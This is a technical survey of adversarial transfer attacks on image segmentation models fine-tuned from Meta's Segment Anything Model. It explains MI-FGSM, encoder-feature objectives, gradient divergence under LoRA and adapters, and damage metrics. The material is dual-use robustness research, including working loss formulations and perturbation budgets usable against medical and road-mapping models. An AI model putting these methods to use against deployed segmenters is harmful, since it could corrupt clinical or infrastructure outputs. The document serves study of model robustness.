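# Adversarial transfer from the Segment Anything Model to segmentation models fine-tuned from it

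## The Segment Anything Model, fine-tuning and adversarial perturbations

Image segmentation divides an image into regions by labeling every pixel, for example as liver or background. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a general-purpose segmentation model that Meta released in 2023. Anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. Other developers fine-tune SAM, which means they continue its training on their own images, to produce models for CT scans, aerial photographs, shadows or camouflaged animals. An adversarial attack makes such a model fail by changing the input image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Because the fine-tuned models all start from the same public weights, an attacker can compute the change on SAM and then use it against a fine-tuned model that the attacker cannot inspect. If the change makes that model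 fail too, researchers say that it transfers.

### SAM's three parts

SAM performs promptable segmentation (Kirillov, Mintun et al., *Segment Anything*, 2023). A user supplies a prompt, such as a click on an object or a rough box around it, and the model returns a mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the object. SAM consists of an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder.

The image encoder is by far the largest part of SAM. It is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers and updates these vectors over many layers, with each vector drawing on the others. SAM's encoder takes an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels in patches of 16 × 16. Its output, the image embedding, is a grid of 64 × 64 positions with 256 features at each. The mask decoder receives nothing else from the image, so a change that scrambles the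 embedding can spoil the masks. Meta published the encoder in three sizes, which are, from smallest to largest, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H. According to *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023), ViT-B has 12 transformer layers and 91 million parameters, and ViT-H has 32 layers. In tests by Kirillov and colleagues, ViT-H did much better than ViT-B but only marginally better than ViT-L.

The prompt encoder turns a click or the corner of a box into a vector of 256 numbers. It shrinks a rough mask and adds it to the image embedding, or adds a learned default vector if there is no mask. The mask decoder then runs two transformer layers in which the prompt vectors and image embedding update each other, enlarges the embedding fourfold and computes the probability that each position belongs to the object. A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so for a single ambiguous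 prompt the decoder returns three masks and estimates the quality of each.

The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation, and once the encoder has produced the embedding, a web browser can generate a mask in about 50 milliseconds. Training the full model took 256 graphics processors. This is one good reason for other developers to keep Meta's encoder and rebuild only the small parts that follow it.

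Meta trained SAM on SA-1B, a dataset of 11 million licensed photographs with 1.1 billion masks, which it built in three rounds. Professional annotators first drew 4.3 million masks with the help of an early version of SAM. They then added 5.9 million masks for objects the model had missed. In the last round, SAM generated masks without annotators, prompted by a 32 × 32 grid of points on each image. This round produced 99.1% of the masks from all three rounds, and SA-1B contains only these automatic masks. To check their quality, annotators corrected about 50,000 of them by hand, and 94% of the originals overlapped with the corrected version by more than 90%. Meta released the dataset for research and the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

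### From SAM to a fine-tuned model

SAM outlines objects without naming them, and its outlines are often poor on images unlike ordinary photographs. A hospital that wants every pixel of a CT slice labelled "liver", "spleen" or "background" therefore cannot use SAM unmodified. SAMed, the model introduced in *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023), is an example of how developers adapt SAM to such tasks.

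Zhang and Liu started from the ViT-B version of SAM and froze the encoder's original weights. They added small trainable matrices beside these weights, a technique called LoRA, to adapt the encoder's output to medical images. They dropped the user's prompt and trained the default vector that SAM uses when no prompt is given. Their modified decoder returns nine masks, one for the background and one for each of eight abdominal organs, and assigns each pixel to the class with the highest score. They trained on 2,212 slices from 18 CT scans in the Synapse collection and tested on 12 other scans.

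SAMed had a Dice score of 81.88 out of 100, close to the best specialised networks of the time, the strongest of which reached 82.43. Fine-tuning only the decoder and leaving Meta's encoder unchanged gave 67.95. The updated part of SAMed has a size of 18.81M, about 5% of the original model's 358M. These figures must be in megabytes, since ViT-B has 91 million parameters. Nearly all of SAMed is therefore the original model, which anyone can download.

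SAM-Adapter takes a similar approach. In *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) froze the ViT-H encoder, inserted small trainable layers called adapters, and fine-tuned SAM's own decoder on shadows, camouflaged objects and polyps. Many other uses followed quickly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists uses ranging from medical images and infrastructure detection to video tracking and image editing. Meta has since published SAM 2 and SAM 3, and *SAM2-Adapter* (2024) extends the same approach to SAM 2.

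### Small changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model fail. The attacker sets a budget ε, the most that any colour value in the image may change. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so with ε = 10, about 4% of the range, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 110 and 130. The budget applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them by the full ε.

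To find a harmful change, the attacker needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one.

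Most attacks on SAM's descendants build on a third version. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients and named the result MI-FGSM, for momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. Each step has two parts:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x+\delta_t)}{\lVert \nabla J(x+\delta_t) \rVert_1}$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

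Here x is the clean image, δ the perturbation so far, J the loss and g the running total, or momentum. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps one large gradient from dominating the total. The clip resets any value that exceeds the budget to the limit. Dong and colleagues could omit it because they chose α = ε/T for T steps, which can never exceed the budget. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) includes it in its form of the method. With ε = 10 and ten steps of size 2, a common choice against SAM, a pixel could change by 20 without the clip.

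One step on an image of three pixels, with μ = 1, α = 2 and ε = 10, looks like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum before the step | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| New gradient | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| New gradient ÷ 0.10 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Momentum after the step | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| Perturbation before the step | +10 | −6 | +2 |
| After moving by 2 | +12 | −8 | +4 |
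| After the clip | +10 | −8 | +4 |

At pixel 1 the new gradient points down, so I-FGSM would have lowered the perturbation to +8, but in MI-FGSM the momentum outweighs the new gradient. Dong and colleagues argue that momentum improves transfer because the plain iterative attack overfits to peculiarities of the one model it works on, and momentum carries the search past them. Their experiments on ImageNet classifiers (networks that name the main object in a photograph) are consistent with this. They computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. Single-step FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. MI-FGSM also fooled Inception v3 on every image, and it fooled Inception v4 on 48.8%.

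*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as I-FGSM with a clipping step and a random starting perturbation.

### What the attacker has

The victim is the model the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can use them to compute gradients. This is the easiest case, but it is unusual when the victim runs on someone else's server.

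In a query attack, the attacker cannot see the victim model's weights but can send it images and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. Some of these attacks need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final decision. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* that both kinds take thousands of queries, which makes them slow and easy to detect.

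A transfer attack requires no access to the victim's weights or outputs. The attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and submits the perturbed image to the victim once. Until recently, work on transfer mostly assumed that the surrogate and victim performed the same task and were trained on the same data, like the two Inception networks above. An attacker targeting a private medical model cannot assume either, and without the training data cannot train a similar model to use as the surrogate.

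Xia and colleagues defined the setting that later attacks on SAM's descendants share. The attacker has SAM's public weights and the image to be altered. The attacker does not have the victim's weights, its training data, the correct labels or any of its answers. Formally, the perturbation δ has to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\tau}\left(f_{\tau}(x),\, f_{\tau}(x+\delta)\right)$$

within the budget ε, where f_τ is the victim for some task τ and the loss measures how far its output on the altered image departs from its output on the clean one. But the attacker cannot evaluate this expression at all, since f_τ is out of reach, and must obtain δ from SAM and x alone. SAM thus serves as the surrogate, and the attacker maximises some stand-in for the real loss on it. The stand-in can be the distance between SAM's own outputs for the clean and the altered image, so the lack of labels does no harm. Dong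 and colleagues, who attacked classifiers, did use the correct label in their loss.

The setting limits the attacker's access to the victim model, but it assumes the attacker knows, or correctly guesses, that the victim was fine-tuned from SAM.

Xia and colleagues attacked SAMed and SAM-Adapter, using ε = 10 and ten steps of size 2. They report scores on clean images identical to those in the original papers.

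### Measuring the damage

Published studies of the attacks use seven different measures of damage, and the same failure can look severe in one and mild in another. Five of the measures compare the model's output with the correct mask pixel by pixel. For example, if an object covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image and a model marks 25 pixels, 15 of them correctly, there are 15 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP), 5 false negatives (FN, object pixels that the model missed) and 70 true negatives (TN). The last two columns of the table give the scores on the same image for a model that marks no pixels and for one that marks every pixel.

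| Measure | Formula | Example | Marks nothing | Marks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Dice | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | average of \|prediction − truth\| | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Balanced error rate (BER) | 100 × [1 − ½(TP/(TP+FN) + TN/(TN+FP))] | 18.75 | 50 | 50 |

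Recall, Dice and IoU fall when an attack succeeds, and MAE and BER rise. Recall ignores false positives, however, so an attack that made a road detector mark the whole image as road would give it perfect recall. Many papers report Dice and IoU as percentages, so SAMed's 81.88 is a Dice of 0.8188.

MAE can also be computed on predicted probabilities, so a model that assigns 0.6 to an object pixel has an error of 0.4 there. An empty prediction has an MAE equal to the object's share of the image, which is misleadingly low for a small object. If an attack raises MAE far above that share, the victim model must be marking a lot of background as object.

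The mean IoU (mIoU) is an average of IoU values over masks, images or classes, depending on the study. Pang and Zhao (2026) stress in *From Formulas to Protocols* that the averaging method can matter more than one might expect. If a model gets a large object nearly right (90 shared pixels out of 100 in the union) and misses a 10-pixel object altogether, the average of the two IoUs is 0.45. Adding up the intersections and unions of both objects before dividing gives 90/110, or 0.82.

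The Hausdorff distance between two masks is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A larger distance means a worse match. If a model outlines an organ of 1,000 pixels perfectly but also marks a single stray pixel 30 pixels away from it, the Dice score is still 0.9995, but the Hausdorff distance is 30. The distance is undefined when the model marks nothing, because there is no second outline, so the evaluator has to adopt a convention for that case.

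The structure measure is the least transparent of the seven. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Structure-measure* because measures based on pixel counts can score a mask with a ruined shape as highly as a good one. It runs from 0 to 1 (higher is better) and averages two parts. The first splits the prediction and the ground truth into four blocks at the object's centre and compares them block by block in brightness, contrast and pattern. The second measures whether the prediction is high and even across the object, and low and even outside it. Inside the object, it equals 2m / (m² + 1 + s), where m is the mean of the predicted probabilities and s is their standard deviation. A model that gives every object pixel 0.5 scores 0.8 there. A model that gives half the object's pixels 1 and the other half 0 has the same mean and absolute error, but scores 0.57 because its prediction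 is uneven.

Under these formulas, an empty prediction scores above 0 because it gets the full score for the background in the second part. If the first part counts as zero, the total is 0.45 for an object that covers a tenth of the image. When an attack pushes a camouflage detector below the score of an empty prediction, the detector does worse on this measure than one that finds nothing.

The balanced error rate, the usual measure for shadow detection, is similarly easy to misread. Xia and colleagues call it the "bit error rate", but Chen and colleagues, whose shadow detector they attack, use the correct name. *Multi-scale Contrastive Adaptor Learning for Segmenting Anything in Underperformed Scenes* (2024) gives the formula in the table above, which averages the share of shadow pixels that the model misses and the share of lit pixels that it wrongly marks as shadow. A detector that marks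 nothing is useless but scores 50, because it misses 100% of the shadow pixels and wrongly marks 0% of the lit ones. A score of 100 would require getting every pixel wrong.

On a standard shadow dataset, Chen and colleagues measured an error score of 40.51 for SAM without fine-tuning, which is close to useless, and 1.43 for their adapted version. The attack by Xia and colleagues raises the error from 1.43 to 12.46, almost ninefold, but this is a partial failure because the detector is still only a quarter of the way from perfect to useless. A score of 12.5 could mean that it misses 24% of the shadow and wrongly marks 1% of the lit area. Even if every error were a missed shadow pixel, it would still find 75% of the shadow.

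## What fine-tuning keeps of SAM and how it changes the attacker's gradient

An attack computed on SAM can exploit only what the victim still shares with SAM, and developers have adapted SAM in very different ways. *Grounded SAM* (2024) uses SAM with no further training. *Segment Anything Model for Road Network Graph Extraction* (Hetang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) retrains the whole encoder and replaces everything after it to build SAM-Road, which turns satellite images into road maps. *AutoSAM* (Shaharabany, Dahan and colleagues, 2023) leaves SAM unchanged and trains a second network to supply its prompts. *MedicoSAM* (2025), which compares ways to fine-tune SAM for medicine, describes the training recipe for MedSAM, a general segmenter for medical images. The table compares these models with SAMed and SAM-Adapter.

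| Model | Weights that stay | Weights that change | New parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM | all of SAM | none | a separate detector that supplies box prompts |
| AutoSAM | image encoder, mask decoder | none | a network that computes the prompt from the image |
| SAMed | image encoder (ViT-B) | mask decoder, default prompt vector | LoRA matrices in the encoder |
| SAM-Adapter | image encoder (ViT-H) | mask decoder | adapters that feed each encoder layer |
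| MedSAM | prompt encoder | image encoder (ViT-B), mask decoder | none |
| SAM-Road | none | image encoder (ViT-B) | mask decoder, decoder that links road points |

### Models that keep the encoder intact

In Grounded SAM, the user types a phrase, Grounding DINO draws a box around each object that matches it, and SAM turns each box into a mask. SAM's weights are unchanged, so an attacker who downloads the same size of SAM has the victim's image encoder. But the detector also receives the perturbed image, and a gradient computed on SAM contains no information about the detector. If the detector still draws the right boxes, SAM gets good prompts, although its image embedding is damaged.

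AutoSAM has a similar structure. Its new prompt network takes the same image as SAM's encoder, and Shaharabany and colleagues trained it by backpropagating through the frozen SAM. *How to Efficiently Adapt Large Segmentation Model(SAM) to Medical Images* (2023) instead drops the prompts, freezes the encoder and trains a prediction head on the encoder's output. The head is a small vision transformer, a convolutional network or a linear layer.

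In the first months after SAM's release, most medical adaptations tuned the prompt encoder and mask decoder and kept the image encoder frozen, according to *SAMedOCT* (2023), which adapts SAM to retinal scans.

### LoRA and adapters

LoRA changes the encoder without overwriting it. In each transformer layer, three matrices turn every patch's feature vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to decide how much each patch draws on the others, and then mixes the values accordingly. For SAMed, Zhang and Liu added a correction to the query and value matrices:

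$$\hat{W} = W + BA$$

W is Meta's matrix and has 768 × 768 entries in ViT-B. A reduces the 768 features to four numbers, and B expands them back to 768. Each A and B pair has 6,144 entries. With two pairs per layer, the 12 layers contain about 147,000 trainable numbers, or 0.16% of the 91 million in ViT-B.

This change is small only in that it affects four directions. A feature vector that A maps to zero passes through the matrix exactly as it does in SAM. But BA can be arbitrarily large in those four directions, and SAMed's 14-point gain in Dice over training the decoder alone suggests that they matter.

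SAMed did worse when its corrections were too large. Zhang and Liu varied the rank, which is the number of values between A and B, and got a Dice score of 78.26 at rank 1, 81.88 at rank 4 and 69.03 at rank 16. When they applied LoRA to all four matrices of the attention step (the fourth processes its output), the score fell to 50.93. They suspect that too much customisation destroys what SAM learned. Unstable training may explain part of the drop, since the rank-4 version reached only 56.54 until they changed the optimiser and raised the learning rate gradually at the start. Either way, a developer who follows their recipe has good reason to stay close to the public model.

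SAM-Adapter instead feeds extra information into the encoder's layers. Chen and colleagues gave each of ViT-H's 32 transformer layers its own small linear layer, followed by a nonlinear function and a second linear layer that all 32 share. The adapters take as input the sum of the patch embedding and the image's high-frequency components, which carry fine texture and edges. Adversarial perturbations often consist largely of fine texture too. SAM has no adapters, so the attacker's gradient on SAM does not include this second route from the pixels into the encoder.

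Xia and colleagues write that developers usually train SAM's prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch, and that all their victims have fully retrained decoders. But SAMed and SAM-Adapter both start from SAM's own mask decoder and fine-tune it, according to their makers. These victims therefore inherit more of SAM than the attack uses, because Xia and colleagues compute their perturbations on the image encoder alone.

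### Full fine-tuning

*MedicoSAM* describes MedSAM as a ViT-B model trained by updating all weights of the image encoder and mask decoder while keeping the prompt encoder frozen. *Generalist medical foundation model improves prostate cancer segmentation from multimodal MRI images* reports that MedSAM was trained on 1,570,263 medical image-mask pairs.

Other accounts of MedSAM contradict this. *SCMamba-SAM*, a paper on transferring SAM to medical tasks, states that MedSAM's developers froze the image encoder and trained only the decoder. In April 2023, Zhang and Liu also listed adapting the encoder as an advantage of SAMed over MedSAM. MedSAM's developers probably trained only the decoder in their first version and the encoder as well in a later one. This makes a large difference to an attacker, because the first version would contain SAM's encoder unchanged. The "medical SAM" that Xia and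 colleagues attack is SAMed, not MedSAM.

Full fine-tuning can still keep some of SAM. Hetang and colleagues trained SAM-Road's encoder at a tenth of the learning rate used for the new parts, so that it would adapt to satellite images more slowly. The new mask decoder has only about 170,000 weights and produces two maps, one of roads and one of intersections. A second new network uses the encoder's features at points along the roads to predict which points connect.

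Hetang and colleagues also trained the same architecture without SAM's weights, starting from a ViT-B pre-trained only on ImageNet. Its F1 score, which measures how well the predicted road network matches the real one around sampled points, was 31.79, against 77.23 for SAM-Road. Its score based on the lengths of routes through the network was 12.39, against 68.37. The researchers attribute the gap to the small size of the road datasets, the larger of which by area has 180 satellite images. SAM-Road therefore depends heavily on SAM's pre-trained encoder, but the comparison does not show how far fine-tuning moved the encoder's weights.

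Road-mapping models still use this design. *LineGraph2Road* (2026) starts from the pre-trained ViT-B encoder and uses SAM's mask decoder without prompts to predict road points, roads and overpasses.

### Proposition 1: how the gradients diverge

The attacker needs the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to each pixel but can compute only SAM's. Proposition 1 of Xia and colleagues gives a formula for the difference.

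The encoder is a chain of m modules, for example its transformer layers. In SAM, module i applies a function fⁱ to the output of the module before it. Fine-tuning adds an unknown function hⁱ, so the victim's module computes

$$y_\tau^i = f^i(y_\tau^{i-1}) + h^i(y_\tau^{i-1})$$

where y_τⁱ is the victim's output after module i and y_τ⁰ is the image. If the module is a single matrix with a LoRA correction, h is BA multiplied by the input. If the developer froze the encoder and added nothing to it, h is zero in every module.

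By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is the product of the gradients of all the modules and of the loss. Writing Δδ_τ for the update that an attacker with full access to the victim would compute, and Δδ_s for the update from SAM, the proposition states:

$$\Delta\delta_\tau - \Delta\delta_s = \nabla L(y_\tau^m)\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\left(\nabla f^i + \nabla h^i\right) - \prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f^i\right)$$

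The first product is the victim's and the second is SAM's. Each gradient is evaluated at y_τⁱ⁻¹, the output of the victim's previous module.

With one pixel, two modules and a loss gradient of 1, the products are ordinary multiplications. Suppose that SAM's modules have gradients 2 and 3, and that fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the first and −4 to the second:

| | SAM | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of module 1 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
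| Gradient of module 2 | 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Product | 6 | −2.5 |
| Sign step with α = 2 | +2 | −2 |

The attacker raises the pixel by 2 because this raises SAM's loss by about 12. The same step lowers the victim's loss by about 5, making the image slightly easier for the victim to segment. The victim's product minus SAM's is −8.5, the sum of three error terms: 2 × (−4) = −8 from the change in module 2, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from the change in module 1, and 0.5 × (−4) = −2 from both changes together. If the 12 layers of ViT-B are the modules, the same expansion has 4,095 error terms.

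Errors do not always weaken the attack. If fine-tuning had changed only module 1, the victim's product would be 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. This is 25% larger than SAM's but has the same sign, and the attack uses only the sign.

In a real encoder the gradients are matrices, and a change in a module can also turn the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels and fine-tuning makes every module turn the gradient by an extra 5°. Over 12 modules the turns add up to 60° if they all go the same way. If each turn goes left or right at random, they partly cancel and the typical total is only about 17°. Small changes can therefore add up to a large error in a deep encoder, but they don't have to. The proposition doesn't estimate the size of hⁱ. Xia and colleagues say that it leads to a "great deviation", but the formula supports this only if the added gradients are large, which has to be measured.

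### What the proposition leaves out

The most important assumption is that both products use the victim's activations, which the attacker cannot compute. When the attacker runs SAM on the image, the second module receives the output of SAM's first module instead of the victim's, and its gradient may be different at that value. Only module 1 receives the same input in both chains, because its input is the image.

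The formula can give a difference of zero even when the gradients of SAM and the victim have opposite signs. In this example, module 1 of SAM has gradient 2 and outputs 1.5. Module 2 squares its input, so its gradient is twice the input, or 3, and SAM's product is again 6. Fine-tuning then lowers module 1's output by 2 for every image, which leaves its gradient at 2. The victim's module 2 now receives −0.5 instead of 1.5, so its gradient is −1 and the victim's product is −2. The proposition evaluates both chains at −0.5, which gives −2 for each and a difference of zero. But the attacker's actual gradient on SAM is 6, so the sign step again goes the wrong way. Modules that only multiply by a fixed matrix avoid this problem because their gradient is the same everywhere, but the gradient of an attention layer depends on its input.

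The formula also assumes that the victim's modules match SAM's one by one. This holds for a copy fine-tuned from the same size of SAM, but not when a perturbation computed on ViT-B is used against a ViT-H model. SAM-Adapter fits the formula imperfectly even at the same size, because its adapters take part of their input from the image, while the proposition assumes that each module's change depends only on the previous module's output. The true gradient of SAM-Adapter is a sum over several routes from the image to the embedding, and the formula covers only one of them.

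Both updates in the proposition also maximise the same loss on the encoder's output, and that loss does not involve the victim's decoder. A perturbation could therefore follow the victim's encoder gradient perfectly and still do little harm, if it changed features that the decoder does not use.

The proposition compares gradients for a single step, before the attack takes their signs, so it does not predict the combined effect of ten steps with momentum. It is mainly useful for identifying a source of error. Xia and colleagues built a loss that adds random noise to the gradient during the attack, so that the perturbation depends less on SAM's exact gradient.

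### The measured gap between SAM and its descendants

Xia and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. For CT scans, they attacked SAM and SAMed with full access to each and measured the cosine similarity of the two perturbations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If every value in both perturbations is at the limit of +10 or −10, the cosine similarity is the share of values whose signs agree minus the share whose signs disagree, so a similarity of 0.2 would mean that 60% of the signs agree.

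They plotted the similarity for MI-FGSM, ILPD (an attack that works on intermediate layers) and their own gradient-robust attack. They conclude from the plot that their loss reduces the deviation, meaning that the perturbations it finds on SAM and SAMed are more alike than those found by the other two attacks.

The comparison is limited as evidence of transfer. It covers only CT scans, and a low similarity does not prove that an attack will fail, because two perturbations can look quite different and both ruin the same mask. MI-FGSM halves SAMed's Dice score despite the mismatch.

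The other test measures the effect on the victim more directly. Xia and colleagues computed perturbations on SAM for a random subset of images, then fed the clean and perturbed versions to SAM's encoder and the victim's. For each encoder they recorded the feature distance, the ℓ2 distance between its outputs for the two versions. If a perturbation changes SAM's features a lot but the victim's only slightly, the gap between the two distances shows how much of the attack was lost in transfer.

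| Victim | MI-FGSM | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|
| SAMed (CT organs) | large loss | small loss |
| SAM-Adapter (shadows) | large loss | small loss |
| SAM-Adapter (camouflage) | almost none | almost none |

On the CT and shadow models, MI-FGSM moved SAM's features far but the victim's relatively little. With UMI-GRAT, the paper's full attack, most of the shift carried over to the victim. On the camouflage model, both attacks moved the victim's features almost as far as SAM's.

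The two victims in the last two rows have the same architecture, and Chen and colleagues trained them with the same optimiser and initial learning rate, so the method of adaptation cannot explain the difference between the rows. Xia and colleagues attribute it to the data and the task, since camouflage images are ordinary photographs and separating an animal from its background is close to what SAM already does.

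SAM's scores before fine-tuning fit this explanation. On COD10K, a large camouflage dataset, the adapters raised SAM's structure measure from 0.783 to 0.883. On shadows, SAM performed very poorly without fine-tuning, so nearly all of the adapted model's performance came from the adapters. An encoder that must learn more of its task presumably drifts further from SAM, though Xia and colleagues did not measure this drift separately from the attack.

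The ℓ2 distances between features are not directly comparable across encoders, because if fine-tuning shrinks all of an encoder's features, the same relative disturbance gives a smaller distance. Part of the gap on CT and shadow images could come from such a change in scale. The distances also measure how far the features moved, not whether the decoder's mask changed.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, measured a different gap on shadow images, the ℓ2 distance between the outputs of SAM's encoder and the victim's encoder for the same perturbed image. They plotted this distance against a statistical measure of how much the perturbed images differ from SA-1B, SAM's training data. They consider an attack better when both numbers are low, and their own attack, VeSCA, does well on both.

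Their explanation starts from the images instead of the modules. SAM and its descendants learned from different data, so their features no longer line up, and the gradients an attacker computes on SAM point in inconsistent directions. They cite Xia and colleagues for the claim about gradients, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation of the mechanism. Their practical advice differs, though. If unfamiliar images cause much of the mismatch, an attacker can also reduce it by pushing the perturbed image's features towards those of ordinary photographs, without modelling what fine-tuning did to the weights.

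Neither study varies the adaptation method while keeping the data and task fixed. SAMed combines LoRA with CT scans and SAM-Road combines full fine-tuning with satellite images, so a difference between them could come from the method or the data. To separate these effects, someone would have to adapt SAM to the same task with a frozen encoder, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning, and then attack all four models with the same perturbations.

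## Attacking the image encoder alone

The fine-tuned models described above all start from SAM's image encoder, but their developers often drop the prompt and retrain or replace the mask decoder. The first attacks on SAM targeted its final masks, so their success depended on the prompt and the decoder. Within months, several groups began attacking the encoder alone, mainly because they wanted one perturbed image to work against every prompt. Fine-tuned models became a target only later.

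### Pushing down the mask scores

SAM's decoder gives every pixel a score and counts the pixel as part of the object if the score is above zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, tried to make the mask disappear by pushing the scores down to −10, a typical value for background pixels. For a prompt p, they looked for the perturbation that solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \left\lVert \max\left(f(x+\delta,\,p),\,-10\right) + 10 \right\rVert^2$$

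where f gives SAM's score for each pixel. A pixel with a score of 6 adds 16² = 256 to the loss, and one with a score of −3 adds 49. A pixel at −14 adds nothing, because the formula treats it as −10. Without this clip, the pixel would add 16 to the loss, and the attack would waste effort on raising its score back towards −10.

Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 8 and ten steps of size 2. They measured the mean IoU between SAM's masks before and after the attack, which is 100% if the masks don't change. It fell to 4.9%, or to 16.4% without the clip. With other losses, they could make SAM produce masks of their choice, such as a cow's outline on a photograph of a dog.

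These figures are for the click used to compute the perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues clicked somewhere else on the same perturbed image, the mean IoU was 42.3%. They attribute this to the perturbation concentrating on the area around the original click and leaving other objects partly intact. Computing the perturbation for 100 clicks at once lowered the IoU for unseen clicks to 12.5%, and using 400 clicks lowered it to 9.7%.

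Using more clicks does not remove the attack's dependence on SAM's decoder. The gradient of this loss passes through the decoder before it reaches the encoder, so the attack favours feature changes that lower that decoder's scores. The fine-tuned decoders of SAMed and SAM-Adapter may respond to somewhat different features. SAM-Road's decoder is entirely new, so the attacker is optimising against a component that SAM-Road does not contain.

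### Moving the features

Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, computed the perturbation without the decoder. They wanted a click on the perturbed image to return the mask that the same click would return on a chosen target image. They first tried this through the decoder with many clicks. With 100 clicks, the mean IoU with the target's masks was 57.57% for the clicks they had used and 47.03% for new ones. Adding clicks narrowed this gap but lowered the IoU for the clicks used, because different clicks require conflicting changes to the perturbation.

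They then minimised the distance between the encoder's features for the two images:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \left\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_{\text{target}}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here φ is SAM's image encoder. The formula contains no prompt, and the IoU rose to 75.71% (a higher IoU means a more successful targeted attack). Two other distance measures gave 74.52% and 75.48%, so the choice of measure made little difference.

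An attacker who only wants the segmentation to fail does not need a target image. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, maximised the distance from the clean image's own features:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \left\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Attacks on fine-tuned models later adopted this objective, which requires only the public encoder and the image. With no perturbation, the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. The attack therefore has to start from a small random perturbation.

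A toy encoder shows which perturbations the attack then finds. Suppose that changing two pixels by a and b changes the two features by 3a + b and b. If each pixel can change by at most 10, the perturbation (10, −10) moves the features by (20, −10), a distance of 22. The perturbation (10, 10) is no larger, but it moves them by (40, 10), a distance of 41. Gradient steps lead to (10, 10) or its mirror image (−10, −10) because the encoder amplifies these directions most. Transfer to a fine-tuned model depends on whether its encoder amplifies the same directions.

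Croce and Hein tested the objective on the ViT-H version of SAM, with full access to the model. They took 100 photographs from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, and prompted SAM with one click for each of 589 objects. The attack took 100 steps. They also computed universal perturbations, each optimised on 100 other photographs and added unchanged to every test image. The table gives the mean IoU between SAM's masks and the correct masks.

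| Budget ε | Perturbation made for each image | One universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 59.86 | 59.86 |
| 1 | 16.71 | 58.98 |
| 2 | 11.63 | 45.09 |
| 4 | 9.42 | 20.08 |
| 8 | 7.33 | 11.24 |

An invisible change of at most one brightness level out of 255 reduced SAM's accuracy by almost three quarters. SAM also failed on the same perturbed image when prompted with several clicks at once or with most boxes, although it still worked with a box around the whole image.

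SAM has an optional mode that segments an image crop by crop and merges the results. In this mode, SAM recovered some objects, especially small ones, probably because part of the perturbation disturbs the features less than the whole does. Croce and Hein restored much of the attack's effect by computing each attack step on a random crop with 80% probability. A fine-tuned model that crops its input might weaken a standard perturbation in the same way.

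### Imitating a deformed image

Croce and Hein's objective only pushes the features away from their original position. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, found that perturbations made this way transfer poorly. They wanted to stop segmentation tools from cutting out artworks and personal photographs, so they needed perturbations that work on models they did not have.

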